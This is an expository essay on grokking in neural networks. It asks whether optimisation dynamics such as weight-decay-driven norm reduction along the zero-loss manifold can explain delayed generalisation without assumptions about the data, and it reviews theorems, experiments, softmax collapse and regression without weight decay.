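# Can optimisation dynamics alone explain delayed generalisation?

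## Delayed generalisation and the terms of the question

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The network generalises if it also gets unseen examples right. Normally, performance on training and unseen examples improves more or less together, or performance on unseen examples peaks early and then gets worse. In delayed generalisation, also called grokking, the network fits its training examples early but does badly on unseen ones for a long time before eventually doing well on them.

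Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, point out that delayed generalisation challenges both early stopping and the habit of ending a training run once the training error is low. It is also a puzzle for theory, because it is not obvious what is still changing once the network gets every training example right.

Some explanations of delayed generalisation use only optimisation, the path that the weights take during training. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that with a small penalty on the size of the weights, this path has a fast phase that fits the training data and a much slower one that shrinks the weights. They also wrote that the theorem does not by itself imply any improvement on unseen data. Explaining that improvement requires a further premise, and people disagree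 about whether the premise has to be about the data.

### The 2022 observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named delayed generalisation "grokking" in their paper *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks of operation tables. A table lists equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ might be addition or the composition of two permutations. They trained the network on a random selection of the equations and tested it on the rest.

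Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The network received each number as a symbol that carried no information about its size. The full table has 9,312 equations (97 numerators times 96 non-zero denominators), and the network trained on half of them. It reached near-perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000 and reached near-perfect accuracy only around step 1,000,000.

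Loss on the held-back equations (a graded measure of error) followed a different course from accuracy. It rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000, while accuracy stayed near chance, and only then fell. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) note in *To Grok Grokking* that researchers usually plot these runs with steps on a logarithmic scale. On that scale the late improvement looks like a cliff, but the climb from chance to near-perfect accuracy took up about nine tenths of the run's steps. The delay, about a hundred times as long as the fitting took, is much more remarkable than the suddenness of the improvement.

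Power and colleagues also reported that the effect depended on the table and on how much of it was used for training. Long delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest that worked at all, and with more data the two curves tracked each other more closely. For the composition of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training equations but never generalised within the step limit, even with 95% of the table. A penalty on the weights more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training procedure, but the researchers left it out of the famous division run to show how late generalisation can begin.

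Others had seen the same behaviour before it had a name. Xu and colleagues trace it to work from 2020 on simplified shallow networks and on matrix sensing, the task of recovering a matrix from a few measurements.

### The terms, in a model with two weights

An example small enough to check by hand can illustrate most of the vocabulary. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained the model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which has two inputs and two weights, on a single example with inputs 1 and 1 and label 2. The hope is that the model learns addition from 1 + 1 = 2.

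The training loss is the average error on the examples used for training. Here, with one example and squared error, it is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The test loss is the average error on examples not used for training, or the expected error over the distribution the data come from. Musat drew test inputs from a normal distribution and labelled them with their sum. If the two inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the expected test loss is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², which is zero only when both weights equal 1.

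Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of very small steps, described by the differential equation dw/dt = −∇F(w), where F is the training loss and ∇F its gradient. Musat started the model at (−1, 1). Gradient flow raises both weights at the same rate until they reach (0, 2), where the training loss is zero. The test loss drops from 4 to 2 and stays there unless a further force acts on the weights.

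Weight decay is such a force. It adds a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights, and in the convention of Boursier and colleagues the equation becomes dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw. If the gradient of F with respect to a weight stays at zero, that weight shrinks exponentially at rate λ, halving in about 693 units of time when λ = 0.001.

The weight settings that fit the single example exactly form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. This line is the model's zero-loss manifold, the connected set of weight settings that all fit the training data exactly. In larger networks the set is usually curved and has many dimensions. The minimum-norm solution is the setting in this set whose weight vector has the smallest norm, or length. On Musat's line it is (1, 1), with a squared norm of 2, compared with 4 at (0, 2).

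The model first moves quickly to the line, and weight decay then moves it slowly along the line towards (1, 1), which corresponds to addition. In Musat's runs, the training loss was very low after about 10 steps, while the test loss took a few hundred. The movement along the line is the slow phase, the part of training after the data are fitted in which the weights still change, but on a much longer time scale. The plateau is the period in which the model has fitted the training data but test performance remains poor.

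In the kernel regime (or lazy regime), a network behaves like a linear model built on the features it had at the start of training. Kumar and colleagues write this as f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀), where w₀ is the initial value of the weights w and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. The output can be a complicated function of the input x, but for any given input it changes linearly with the weights, at rates set by w₀. The approximation is exact for a network with a frozen hidden layer, in which only the output weights learn. Large initial weights push an ordinary network towards the same behaviour.

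In the feature-learning (or rich) regime, the features themselves change. The standard example is networks that learn modular addition. As Musat recounts from earlier work, these networks gradually arrange the vectors that represent the numbers on a circle, which lets them add combinations that were not in the training data. Many accounts of grokking place the early fit in the kernel regime and the late improvement in the feature-learning regime. Musat's two-weight model is linear throughout, so it never leaves the kernel regime, yet it still shows a delay.

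### Two kinds of assumption about the data

"An assumption about the data" can mean two different things, and a good deal of the disagreement gets muddled when they run together.

Statistical assumptions concern how inputs are distributed, how examples are sampled, or how many examples there are relative to the dimension. An assumption about the target concerns the true rule that labels every input, seen or unseen. In the two-weight model, the normal distribution of test inputs is a statistical assumption, while the choice of the sum as the right answer is an assumption about the target. The training set does not determine that choice, because "double the second number" also gives 2 for the inputs 1 and 1.

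The separation is clearer in the division table, whose inputs are all pairs of whole numbers below 97 in which the second is non-zero. The researchers split the table at random, so the distribution of inputs is fully known, but knowing it does not determine what belongs in an empty cell. Conversely, someone could know that the rule is division and still not know whether half the table is enough for a given network to learn it.

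Theoretical papers on grokking usually need both assumptions about the target and statistical assumptions. Xu and colleagues study a linear model on fixed features and assume a realisable target, which means that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the true rule exactly. They also require a large enough number of examples n and a number of features m well above n, but leave the shape of the input distribution mostly open. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) uses a target in which one input coordinate determines the label and the others are random noise. Its statistical assumptions are that the examples are independent draws and that n stands in a certain ratio to the number of noise coordinates.

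Kumar and colleagues derive two conditions for delayed generalisation. The network's initial features must be badly aligned with the target, and the training set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

### The explanation as an argument

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gave an early, informal version of the optimisation-based explanation. If a network starts with large weights, training quickly reaches nearby weights that fit the training data and also have a large norm. Weight decay then shrinks the norm until it reaches a range in which networks generalise well. If the norm starts at w₀ and this range lies around w_c, weight decay at rate λ takes a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/λ to reach it, so halving λ doubles the delay.

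Liu and colleagues checked this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples, starting from weights twice the usual size. For weight decays from 0.03 to 1, the number of steps to 95% training accuracy did not depend on the weight decay, while the number to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. This is good evidence for the time scale but weaker evidence that optimisation explains the improvement, because the formula contains w_c, and they identified the good range of norms from where the test loss was low.

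Boursier and colleagues replaced the informal account of the weights with a theorem and kept the rest of the reasoning. The reasoning is as follows.

1. Training first fits the data and then slowly shrinks the weights while the fit holds.
2. The first fitted solution generalises poorly.
3. The later solution, which has a smaller norm, generalises better.

C: Therefore the test loss falls, and it falls long after the training loss has.

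The conclusion follows, at least if "slowly" in premise 1 means slowly compared with the fitting. But premise 1 concerns only the weights and the training loss, while premises 2 and 3 concern unseen data. Premise 1 takes the training set as given and requires nothing about where it came from or how unseen inputs are labelled. In this sense, Boursier and colleagues can say that "no statistical assumptions are made".

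Boursier and colleagues support premises 2 and 3 by appealing to experience. They note that solutions reached from large initial weights often generalise poorly, and that lower norms often go together with better generalisation. On that basis they call their result a natural explanation of grokking. One can read this as treating the two premises as broad regularities about neural networks, reliable enough that they need not be restated for each dataset. Xu and colleagues object that the earlier work does not amount to a proof of grokking, because it does not prove that the unpenalised solution fails to generalise or that the penalised one succeeds. Gning and Dohmatob go further and hold that explaining the length of the delay "requires understanding both optimization and statistics".

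Premise 1 is also disputed. Kumar and colleagues trained networks without weight decay and saw delayed generalisation while the norm of the weights increased, so slow shrinking of the weights cannot explain the delay in those networks. An optimisation-based explanation might still work if another slow process replaced weight decay, but premises 2 and 3 would then need rewording too, since premise 3 attributes the improvement to a smaller norm.

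The dispute is over which premises depend on facts about the data, and on what kind of facts. Someone who thinks optimisation is enough has to show that premises 2 and 3 hold because of the network and its training procedure. The opposing view is that each premise is true for some targets and sample sizes and false for others. If so, an explanation that omits the target and sample size is incomplete.

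## What optimisation theory proves: fast fitting, then slow norm reduction

Boursier and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) proved premise 1 of the argument, that training first fits the data and then slowly shrinks the weights while the fit holds. Their proof covers a wide class of training losses in the limit of very small weight decay. Several details of the theorem limit what we can conclude from it about test loss.

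### The assumptions

The theorem compares two paths that start from the same initial weights w₀. The unregularised flow follows dw/dt = −∇F(w). The regularised flow adds weight decay and follows dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw, which is gradient flow on the penalised loss F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². The penalised loss therefore never increases along the regularised path, and the proofs use this fact repeatedly.

F does not have to come from a neural network, or from data at all. The assumptions concern only its shape.

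F has to be smooth, so that its slope and curvature change without jumps as the weights change. It also has to be definable, a technical condition that rules out functions that oscillate infinitely often. Definability guarantees that a gradient flow that stays in a bounded region converges to a single point.

The unregularised flow must stay in such a bounded region. Training without weight decay then ends at a finite setting of the weights, written Φ(w₀).

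Finally, the points where the flow can end must form a smooth surface of local minima, the manifold M. The loss is constant along M, so its curvature in those directions is zero, but it must curve upwards in every direction that leads off M. In the two-weight model, M is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the loss rises quadratically with distance from it.

The theorem does not require the training loss on M to be zero. If the unregularised flow got stuck at a local minimum with a substantial training loss, the theorem would still apply, and the weights would drift along a surface of equally bad fits. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the "fits the data" part of premise 1, which depends on the network and the training set. That part usually holds when the network has many more weights than training labels.

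### The two phases

Over any fixed stretch of training time, the distance between the two paths goes to zero as λ does (Proposition 1). The proof bounds the distance at time t by λ·t·e^(ct)·R, which goes to zero with λ when t is fixed. Here c limits how quickly the gradient of F can change from one point to the next, and R is the largest weight norm in the region.

The exponential makes the bound useless for long times, so the proof has to switch from the fast phase to the slow one before the bound grows too large. Boursier and colleagues switch at t = ln(1/λ)/(2c), when the bound is √λ·ln(1/λ)/(2c) times R. As λ goes to zero, this bound also goes to zero, while t goes to infinity, so the unregularised flow has time to come arbitrarily close to its end point. With c = 1 and λ = 0.001, the switch comes after about 3.5 units of time, whereas weight decay takes something like 1/λ = 1,000 units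 to have much effect.

To see the slow phase, one measures time in units of 1/λ. Writing s = λt, the regularised flow becomes dw/ds = −w − (1/λ)∇F(w). The pull of the training loss now carries a factor 1/λ, so it is enormous wherever the gradient is not close to zero, and it holds the weights against M. In the limit they follow

dw/ds = −P(w)w, starting from Φ(w₀),

where P(w) is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space of M at w, the set of directions in which one can move without leaving M (to first order). Weight decay pulls the weights straight towards the origin. The training loss cancels the part of that pull that would take them off M, and they follow the part that is left. Along this path half the squared norm changes at rate −‖P(w)w‖², so the norm falls until the pull has no component along M. In fact the path is steepest descent on the norm within M, which mathematicians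 call a Riemannian gradient flow.

By Proposition 2, the regularised path in slow time converges to the solution of this equation, uniformly on any interval from ε to T with ε > 0. The interval must exclude s = 0 because the regularised path starts at w₀ for every λ, whereas the limiting path starts at Φ(w₀). In the limit, the entire fast phase becomes a jump from w₀ to Φ(w₀) at s = 0.

The two-weight model shows all of this and can be solved exactly. The training loss has the same gradient for both weights, so it doesn't affect their difference, which obeys d(w₁ − w₂)/dt = −λ(w₁ − w₂). From the starting point (−1, 1), the difference is −2e^(−λt). The sum of the weights approaches 8/(4 + λ), just short of 2, at rate 4 + λ. With λ = 0.001, the sum gets within 1% of its final value after about 1.2 units of time, while the difference takes about 4,600 units to shrink to 1% of its initial value.

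The formula −2e^(−λt) also shows why the order of limits matters. If λ goes to zero first, with t fixed, the difference tends to −2, and letting t grow afterwards gives the weights (0, 2). If t goes to infinity first, the difference vanishes for every positive λ, and letting λ shrink afterwards gives (1, 1). In general, taking λ to zero first gives the end of the fast phase, and taking t to infinity first gives the end of the slow phase. An actual run has a fixed λ and length, so it resembles the first limit when λt is much smaller than 1 and the second when λt is much larger than 1.

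### Where the slow phase ends

For each positive λ, the regularised path converges to a final point. By Proposition 3, as λ goes to zero these final points can only accumulate at points on M where P(w)w = 0, which means that the remaining pull of weight decay is perpendicular to M. These are the KKT points of the problem of minimising the norm on M. Lyu and colleagues showed in 2023 that certain networks approach such points if they start from extremely large weights, but did not describe the drift along the manifold.

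A KKT point need not be the minimum-norm solution. When M is flat, as in linear regression, the only KKT point is the minimum-norm solution. A curved M can have several KKT points, including saddle points of the norm and local minima far above the global minimum, and the initial weights can determine which one the slow path reaches. Under the stronger assumption that the slow path converges to a strict local minimum w* of the norm on M, Proposition 4 shows that the final point of the regularised flow converges to w* as λ goes to zero.

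The theorem also allows the slow phase to be trivial. In linear regression, a model that starts from w₀ = 0 reaches the minimum-norm solution at the end of the fast phase, so weight decay barely changes the weights after that. A delay therefore requires initial weights from which the unregularised flow ends some distance from a KKT point.

### How the proof gets rid of the fast motion

Proposition 2 is hard to prove because the term (1/λ)∇F(w) can grow without bound as λ goes to zero. The proof therefore follows Φ(w) instead of w. For any point w near M, Φ(w) is the point on M that the unregularised flow would reach from w. In the two-weight model, Φ keeps the difference of the weights and changes their sum to 2, so Φ(−1, 1) = (0, 2).

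By the chain rule, Φ(w) changes at the rate

dΦ(w)/ds = −DΦ(w)·[w + (1/λ)∇F(w)],

where DΦ(w) is the matrix of derivatives of Φ. The unregularised flow moves in the direction −∇F(w), and Φ has the same value all along that flow, because every point on it leads to the same end point. So DΦ(w)·∇F(w) is exactly zero, and the dangerous term disappears no matter how small λ is. What is left is dΦ(w)/ds = −DΦ(w)·w.

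The link to the slow equation is that, on M, the matrix DΦ(w) is the projection P(w). A small step along M stays on M to first order, and Φ leaves points on M fixed, so DΦ leaves tangent directions unchanged. After a small step perpendicular to M, the flow returns almost exactly to the starting point, so DΦ sends perpendicular directions to zero.

The proof also has to show that w stays close to Φ(w), since otherwise we could infer little about one from an equation for the other. The penalised loss never rises, so once the weights have come close to M, the training loss can exceed its value on M only slightly. Because the loss curves upwards off M, the weights must then stay nearby. The curvature assumption is essential because if the loss were almost flat in some direction off M, weight decay could carry the weights a long way in that direction while barely raising the training loss.

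The use of Φ predates the literature on grokking. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, used it for stochastic gradient descent, where random noise in the gradients, rather than weight decay, causes a slow drift along the manifold. They chose Φ because it removes the term that would otherwise diverge, and they proved that its derivative on the manifold is the projection. They adapted the approach from Katzenberger's 1991 paper on random processes that a strong force holds to a surface. Boursier and colleagues note that Proposition 2 would follow from existing results of this kind once one handles the junction between the phases, but their proof is self-contained and needs weaker assumptions.

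### A second derivation, and what happens in the first layer

Musat reached the same conclusion about the slow phase with a more geometric argument, and describes the work of Boursier and colleagues as concurrent and very similar. He assumes squared error and a network that can fit the training set exactly, and his analysis begins once the network has fitted it. It therefore doesn't cover the fast phase or the junction between the two phases.

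Musat adds the penalty λ‖w‖² to the training loss, without the factor of one half, which only changes the unit of time. Since the penalised loss cannot rise, the training loss cannot exceed λ‖w(0)‖², where w(0) is the fitted solution. If that solution has a squared norm of 100 and λ is 0.001, the training loss stays below 0.1. A small enough λ keeps the weights arbitrarily close to the zero-loss set.

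His main theorem is that, in a region without irregular points, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and any direction tangent to that set is at most a constant times the distance to the set. The gradient therefore becomes perpendicular to the set as the weights approach it. The weights settle at a distance of order λ, where the loss gradient balances the perpendicular part of weight decay, so the gradient is also of order λ. Its component along the set is only of order λ², so weight decay, which is of order λ, almost entirely determines the motion along the set.

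Musat stresses that this claim is stronger than saying that weight decay reduces the norm, because the weights should also take the steepest norm-reducing direction available on the zero-loss set. He tested it on five two-layer networks with 128 hidden units that learned addition modulo 11 with λ = 0.0001. He compared the weights' actual movement, averaged over ten steps, with an estimate of the steepest direction. The two agreed best during the late improvement in test loss. The test set had only seven pairs of numbers, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction in which the weights move than about generalisation.

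He then asked how the first layer moves during the slow phase, since the first layer holds the features. Let X be the training inputs, Y the training labels, W₁ the first-layer weights and H = σ(XW₁) the resulting hidden activations, where σ is the activation function. Suppose that the second layer is always the smallest one that fits Y given the current features. The cost that the first layer minimises is then

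λ‖W₁‖² + λ·Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y).

The second part is λ times the squared norm of that smallest second layer. It is low when the features make the training labels cheap to fit. Differentiating gives a closed form for the first layer, with time in units of 1/(2λ):

dW₁/ds ≈ Xᵀ[(AYYᵀAH) ⊙ σ′(XW₁)] − W₁, where A = (HHᵀ)⁻¹

and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The last term is ordinary weight decay. The first pushes the features towards ones with which a smaller second layer suffices. Slow norm reduction can therefore cause feature learning, which many accounts of grokking treat as a separate explanation.

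To check the formula, Musat simulated it for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden units and 70% of the 703 pairs in training. He recomputed the second layer at every step to keep the training loss at exactly zero. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than guessing for about 500 steps (0.5 units of slow time at his step size of 0.001) and reached 100% after about 2,000 steps (2 units). The vectors for the numbers also formed circles, as in ordinary training on this task. These runs have no fast phase, so the entire plateau and improvement occurred during norm reduction on the zero-loss set.

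The closed form assumes that the second layer adapts much faster than the first, which the two-phase theorem does not establish. But part of the second layer does not affect the training outputs and shrinks only through weight decay, on the same time scale as the first layer moves. Musat offers the assumption as an approximation, and in the simulation it appears to preserve the main features of training.

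The formula contains the training labels but no information about unseen ones. If the labels in Y were random, the first layer would still move towards features that could fit them with a smaller weight norm, even though there would be no pattern to generalise to unseen data.

### The experiments

Boursier and colleagues ran three experiments. The clearest example is matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. They generated a random 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same three rows. The model was a product UVᵀ of two matrices with 20 rows and 10 columns each, so it could represent any 20 by 20 matrix of rank up to 10. They trained it on half the entries by gradient descent, with a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.001, starting from standard normal weights.

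The training loss fell to almost zero by about t = 1, or 100 steps, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. At that point the product had well over three large singular values (which measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes), though it needed only three. From about t = 100, all but three of them began to decay. The weight norm began to fall around t = 1/λ = 1,000. By t = 10,000, or a million steps, the remaining three had approached the true values and the product matched the original matrix, including the entries left out of training.

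The reason is the known identity that the smallest ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² among all pairs U and V with a given product is twice the sum of the product's singular values. A small weight norm therefore means a small sum of singular values, and minimising that sum tends to produce low rank. The true matrix had low rank, so the slow phase moved the model towards it.

The amount of data was also favourable. A 20 by 20 matrix has 111 degrees of freedom at rank 3 and 300 at rank 10. The 200 visible entries were too few to determine a rank 10 matrix, which left room for a bad early fit. But they outnumbered the degrees of freedom of the true matrix, which had rank 3.

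The second experiment used a two-layer network with a single input and 100 hidden ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. It learned from 10 points drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, whose labels came from a sum of three ReLU functions. The initial weights had variance 4, and λ was again 0.001. By t = 1 the network had almost fitted the 10 points but predicted poorly between them. The norm began to fall around t = 1,000. By about t = 100,000 the network still fitted the points, but with a much smaller norm and much better predictions. Its graph had only a few kinks, like that of the function that produced the labels.

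The third experiment used a diagonal linear network, a toy model whose coefficients are products uᵢvᵢ of two weights. It had 61 wave-like features of a single input, three of which appeared in the true function. With 12 training points and λ = 0.0001, the model fitted the data by t = 100 and reached zero test loss by about t = 100,000. An identity similar to the one for matrices explains this result. When the norm of u and v is small, so is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and minimising that sum favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero.

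These runs are good evidence that the two phases occur at realistic values of λ, and that the improvement on unseen data coincides with the fall in the norm. But all three targets suit small-norm solutions, because the true matrix had low rank, the true curve had few kinks, and the true coefficients were mostly zero. If the entries of the 20 by 20 matrix had been independent and random, the model could presumably have gone through the same two phases, but the visible entries would have carried no information about the hidden ones.

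### From a smaller norm to a lower test loss

The theorem does not imply an improvement on unseen data, so Boursier and colleagues rely mostly on experience to argue that a smaller norm leads to better predictions. They suggest that delayed generalisation could be a good compromise in practice, because large initial weights make fitting fast and weight decay can remove the excess norm later. Very small initial weights can make fitting slow or leave the model with a poor fit.

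It is a reasonable rule of thumb that models with small norms predict well, but there are exceptions. Junior et al. (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found many cases without weight decay in which the norm grew and the model still generalised. They conclude that the norm is not a reliable proxy for generalisation when something other than weight decay shapes the solution. Their cases show that generalising is not the same thing as having a small norm, but they leave open whether a falling norm usually helps.

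In two of their examples, Boursier and colleagues rely on more than experience to link a smaller norm to better generalisation. One is linear regression with training loss ‖Xw − y‖², where more than one w fits the data. The fast phase ends at the fitted solution closest to the initial weights w₀, and the slow phase ends at the minimum-norm solution. These solutions differ by the part of w₀ that the training data never affected. Boursier and colleagues expect the minimum-norm solution to generalise better, citing a 2020 paper by Bartlett and colleagues on benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well.

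The paper by Bartlett and colleagues is a work of statistics. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, describe it as part of a line of work on when a model can fit its training data exactly and still predict accurately. This depends on how the inputs are distributed, which the two-phase theorem does not specify. Removing an arbitrary leftover of the initial weights plausibly helps by itself, but whether the remaining solution predicts well depends on the data.

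The other example is the diagonal network. To explain why its test loss fell to zero, Boursier and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values recovers the sparsest solution if the training inputs satisfy a restricted isometry condition, meaning roughly that the measurements nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector. They do not check whether their 12 points satisfy this condition. Even if they do, the sparsest solution helps with unseen data only because the true function is sparse.

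So the mathematical support for premise 3 in their paper comes from theorems about data. Kur and colleagues make the related point that any complete guarantee of grokking has to establish that the model fits early, that it generalises poorly for a long time afterwards, and that its test error finally falls. The two-phase theorem establishes the first, provided that M consists of exact fits. For the other two, it gives a time scale and a change in the weights, but no values of the test loss.

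### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem describes the weights only in the limit as λ goes to zero with F fixed, and it gives no simple error estimate for the λ of an actual run. In linear regression, for example, if the training loss is half the squared error, the weights converge at rate σ² + λ in each direction that the data determine, where σ is the corresponding singular value of the data matrix. In the remaining directions, the initial weights decay at rate λ. If some σ² is no larger than λ, part of the fitting is about as slow as the norm reduction, so the two phases are not cleanly separated.

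ReLU networks fall outside the theorem because their training loss is not smooth. The training path crosses a non-smooth point whenever a kink in the network's graph moves past a training input, even though, as Musat points out, such points have zero volume in weight space. The ReLU run of Boursier and colleagues therefore illustrates their mechanism but is not covered by their theorem.

Singular points, where the set of fitted solutions is not a smooth surface, for instance because two branches cross, are a more awkward gap. Boursier and colleagues remove these points in the diagonal network and in some matrix problems, and apply the theorem as long as the slow path stays away from them. But norm reduction leads to sparse vectors and low-rank matrices, which are often singular points. If the slow path converges to a singular point, Proposition 4 no longer covers the end of training, and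 Boursier and colleagues leave that case open.

Musat proves that the zero-loss set has no singular points for almost every choice of training labels, but the labels in these two experiments are exceptions. "Almost every" means all choices except a set of zero volume, and labels that come from a simple rule can fall within that set. The diagonal network has 12 training outputs. At a solution with only three non-zero coefficients, where both weights are zero for each of the others, small changes in the weights can move those outputs in at most three independent directions, so the solution is singular by Musat's definition. In the matrix experiment, small changes around a rank-3 solution can move the 200 visible entries in at most 111 independent directions. So in both experiments the solution that recovers the target exactly is a singular point. The theorem can describe the drift towards it,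 but the evidence that the weights get there is experimental.

The theorem also excludes classification with separable data, where the network can classify every training example correctly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, then keeps falling as the weights grow and reaches zero only in the limit of infinite weights. The unregularised flow is therefore unbounded, and there is no surface of exact fits at finite weights for it to drift along. Neither Boursier and colleagues nor Musat covers this case, which includes the division task of Power and colleagues, where the network picks one of 97 symbols. Their best-known run on that task also used no weight decay, so if a slow phase accounts for its delay, something other than weight decay must have driven that phase.

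## Slow phases without weight decay, and penalties other than the norm

Without weight decay, the weights follow dw/dt = −∇F(w), so they stop wherever the gradient of the training loss is zero. With squared error, the gradient is zero at every exact fit, including (0, 2) in the two-weight model. So if a network generalises late without weight decay, either the gradient was not yet zero when the network seemed to have fitted its data, or something other than the gradient moved the weights.

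Parameters can still move far when the training loss is low, provided the loss is shallow enough. Suppose the training loss F has a minimum of zero and, near the fitted solutions, its squared gradient norm is at least 2μF for some positive constant μ. Then the rest of the path has length at most √(2F/μ). If F = 0.0001 and μ = 1, this bound is about 0.014, so the test loss can hardly change. If μ = 0.00001, the bound is about 4.5, which leaves room for a very different solution.

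Suppose a linear regression has a training loss of half the squared error, and its training inputs vary in two directions, with squared singular values of 1 and 0.0001. The weights start with an error of 1 in each direction. By t = 10 the first error is almost zero and the training loss is about 0.00005, but the second error is still 0.999 and takes about 10,000 units of time to fall to 0.37. If unseen inputs vary much more in the second direction than the training inputs do, the test loss falls long after the training loss looks like zero, because the model is still finishing its fit to the training data.

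### Classification losses that never reach zero

With cross-entropy, no finite weights fit the data exactly, so the flow never stops. A classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. If the correct logit exceeds the others by m, the loss on that example and its gradient are both roughly proportional to e^(−m). In the simplest linear model, dm/dt is about e^(−m), so m grows like the logarithm of time. Each further increase of 1 in m takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

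As the weights grow, in many models their direction turns slowly towards a maximum-margin solution, in which the smallest gap on the training set is as large as possible for a given weight norm. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024), a paper on overtraining in sensory cortex, cites a proof that this process causes delayed generalisation on certain classes of tasks. Boursier and colleagues also accept that classification can show the delay without weight decay, but they cite work by Lyu and colleagues in which the change came much later and was less sharp without it, as logarithmic growth of the weights would suggest.

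This is the most obvious candidate explanation for the best-known division run of Power and colleagues. But a proof for certain tasks doesn't establish that a transformer learning division improves for this reason.

### Rounding errors can end the slow phase

The cross-entropy gradient never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but on a computer rounding can make it zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many failures to generalise without regularisation to this rounding.

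Computing the loss involves adding up the exponentials of all the logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Since e^(−16) is about 2⁻²³, the other answers stop affecting the sum once the correct logit exceeds theirs by about 16. The computed loss on that example is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

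The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay and using the whole training set at every step. When the training set contained 40% of the pairs, collapse set in before the network made any progress on the test set. With larger training sets, the network began to generalise but stopped when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic postponed the collapse and allowed higher test accuracy, while 16-bit arithmetic had the opposite effect. When they deliberately set the gradient for the correct answer to zero, generalisation stopped in a very similar way.

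They also replaced the exponential with a function they call StableMax, which grows only linearly for positive logits. Without any regularisation, networks then generalised late on modular addition, sparse parity (where the label depends on whether a few chosen bits of a longer string have an even or odd sum) and a small set of handwritten digits. The weight norm rose substantially during these runs, as it did in those of Kumar and colleagues.

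The StableMax runs are weaker evidence that rounding errors were the only obstacle, because StableMax also makes the gradient shrink far more slowly as the logits grow, which would speed up late learning even in exact arithmetic. Comparing 32-bit with 64-bit arithmetic is a cleaner test, since only the precision differs, but with 64-bit arithmetic the network trained on 40% of the pairs still did not generalise.

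Prieto and colleagues also found that after the network classifies all its training examples correctly, but before the collapse, much of the gradient points in a direction that scales up all the logits together. Moving in this direction lowers the loss without changing any predictions. When they removed this part of the gradient, the network generalised quickly, with no initial phase of overfitting. On this account, the weights move during the plateau, but mostly in a direction that doesn't affect accuracy.

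The input encoding also mattered. The network normally received each number as a list of 113 entries with a single 1. When the researchers used 14 random bits per number instead, training and test accuracy rose together. The rule was still modular addition and the optimiser had no weight decay, but the data had become harder to memorise.

### Regression without weight decay

In their main experiments, Kumar and colleagues found delayed generalisation in regression using plain gradient descent without weight decay. This conflicts with Boursier and colleagues' statement that, to the best of their knowledge, delayed generalisation cannot occur in regression without weight decay.

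The network in these experiments has N hidden units and computes

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The target is ½(b · x)², where b is a fixed vector, and the inputs x have D independent Gaussian coordinates. The number α scales the output. When α is large, a small change in the weights is enough to fit the labels, so the features barely change and the network stays close to the kernel regime. The number ε determines how well the initial features can represent quadratic functions such as the target.

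In the kernel regime, this network fits linear functions at a speed proportional to 1/D and most quadratic functions at a speed of order 1/D². It therefore starts by fitting the labels with a linear function, even though the target has no linear part. Later, the hidden weights turn towards b.

For Gaussian inputs, Kumar and colleagues could write the test loss as a sum of three terms. The first measures whether the hidden weights have the right overall size, the second measures how well they line up with b, and the third is the power the network puts into linear functions. In their run, the linear term caused the initial rise in test loss. The late fall began after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set), as the weights lined up with b. This explains the test loss directly, using both the target and the distribution of the inputs.

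Raising α lengthens the delay, and lowering it enough removes the delay. But raising α can't lengthen the delay without limit and still lead to generalisation, because as α goes to infinity the network stays in the kernel regime and its final test loss is poor. The zero-gradient argument leads to the same conclusion. If the network fit the training data exactly while in the kernel regime, the gradient would be zero and it would never learn new features, so feature learning has to start while some training error remains.

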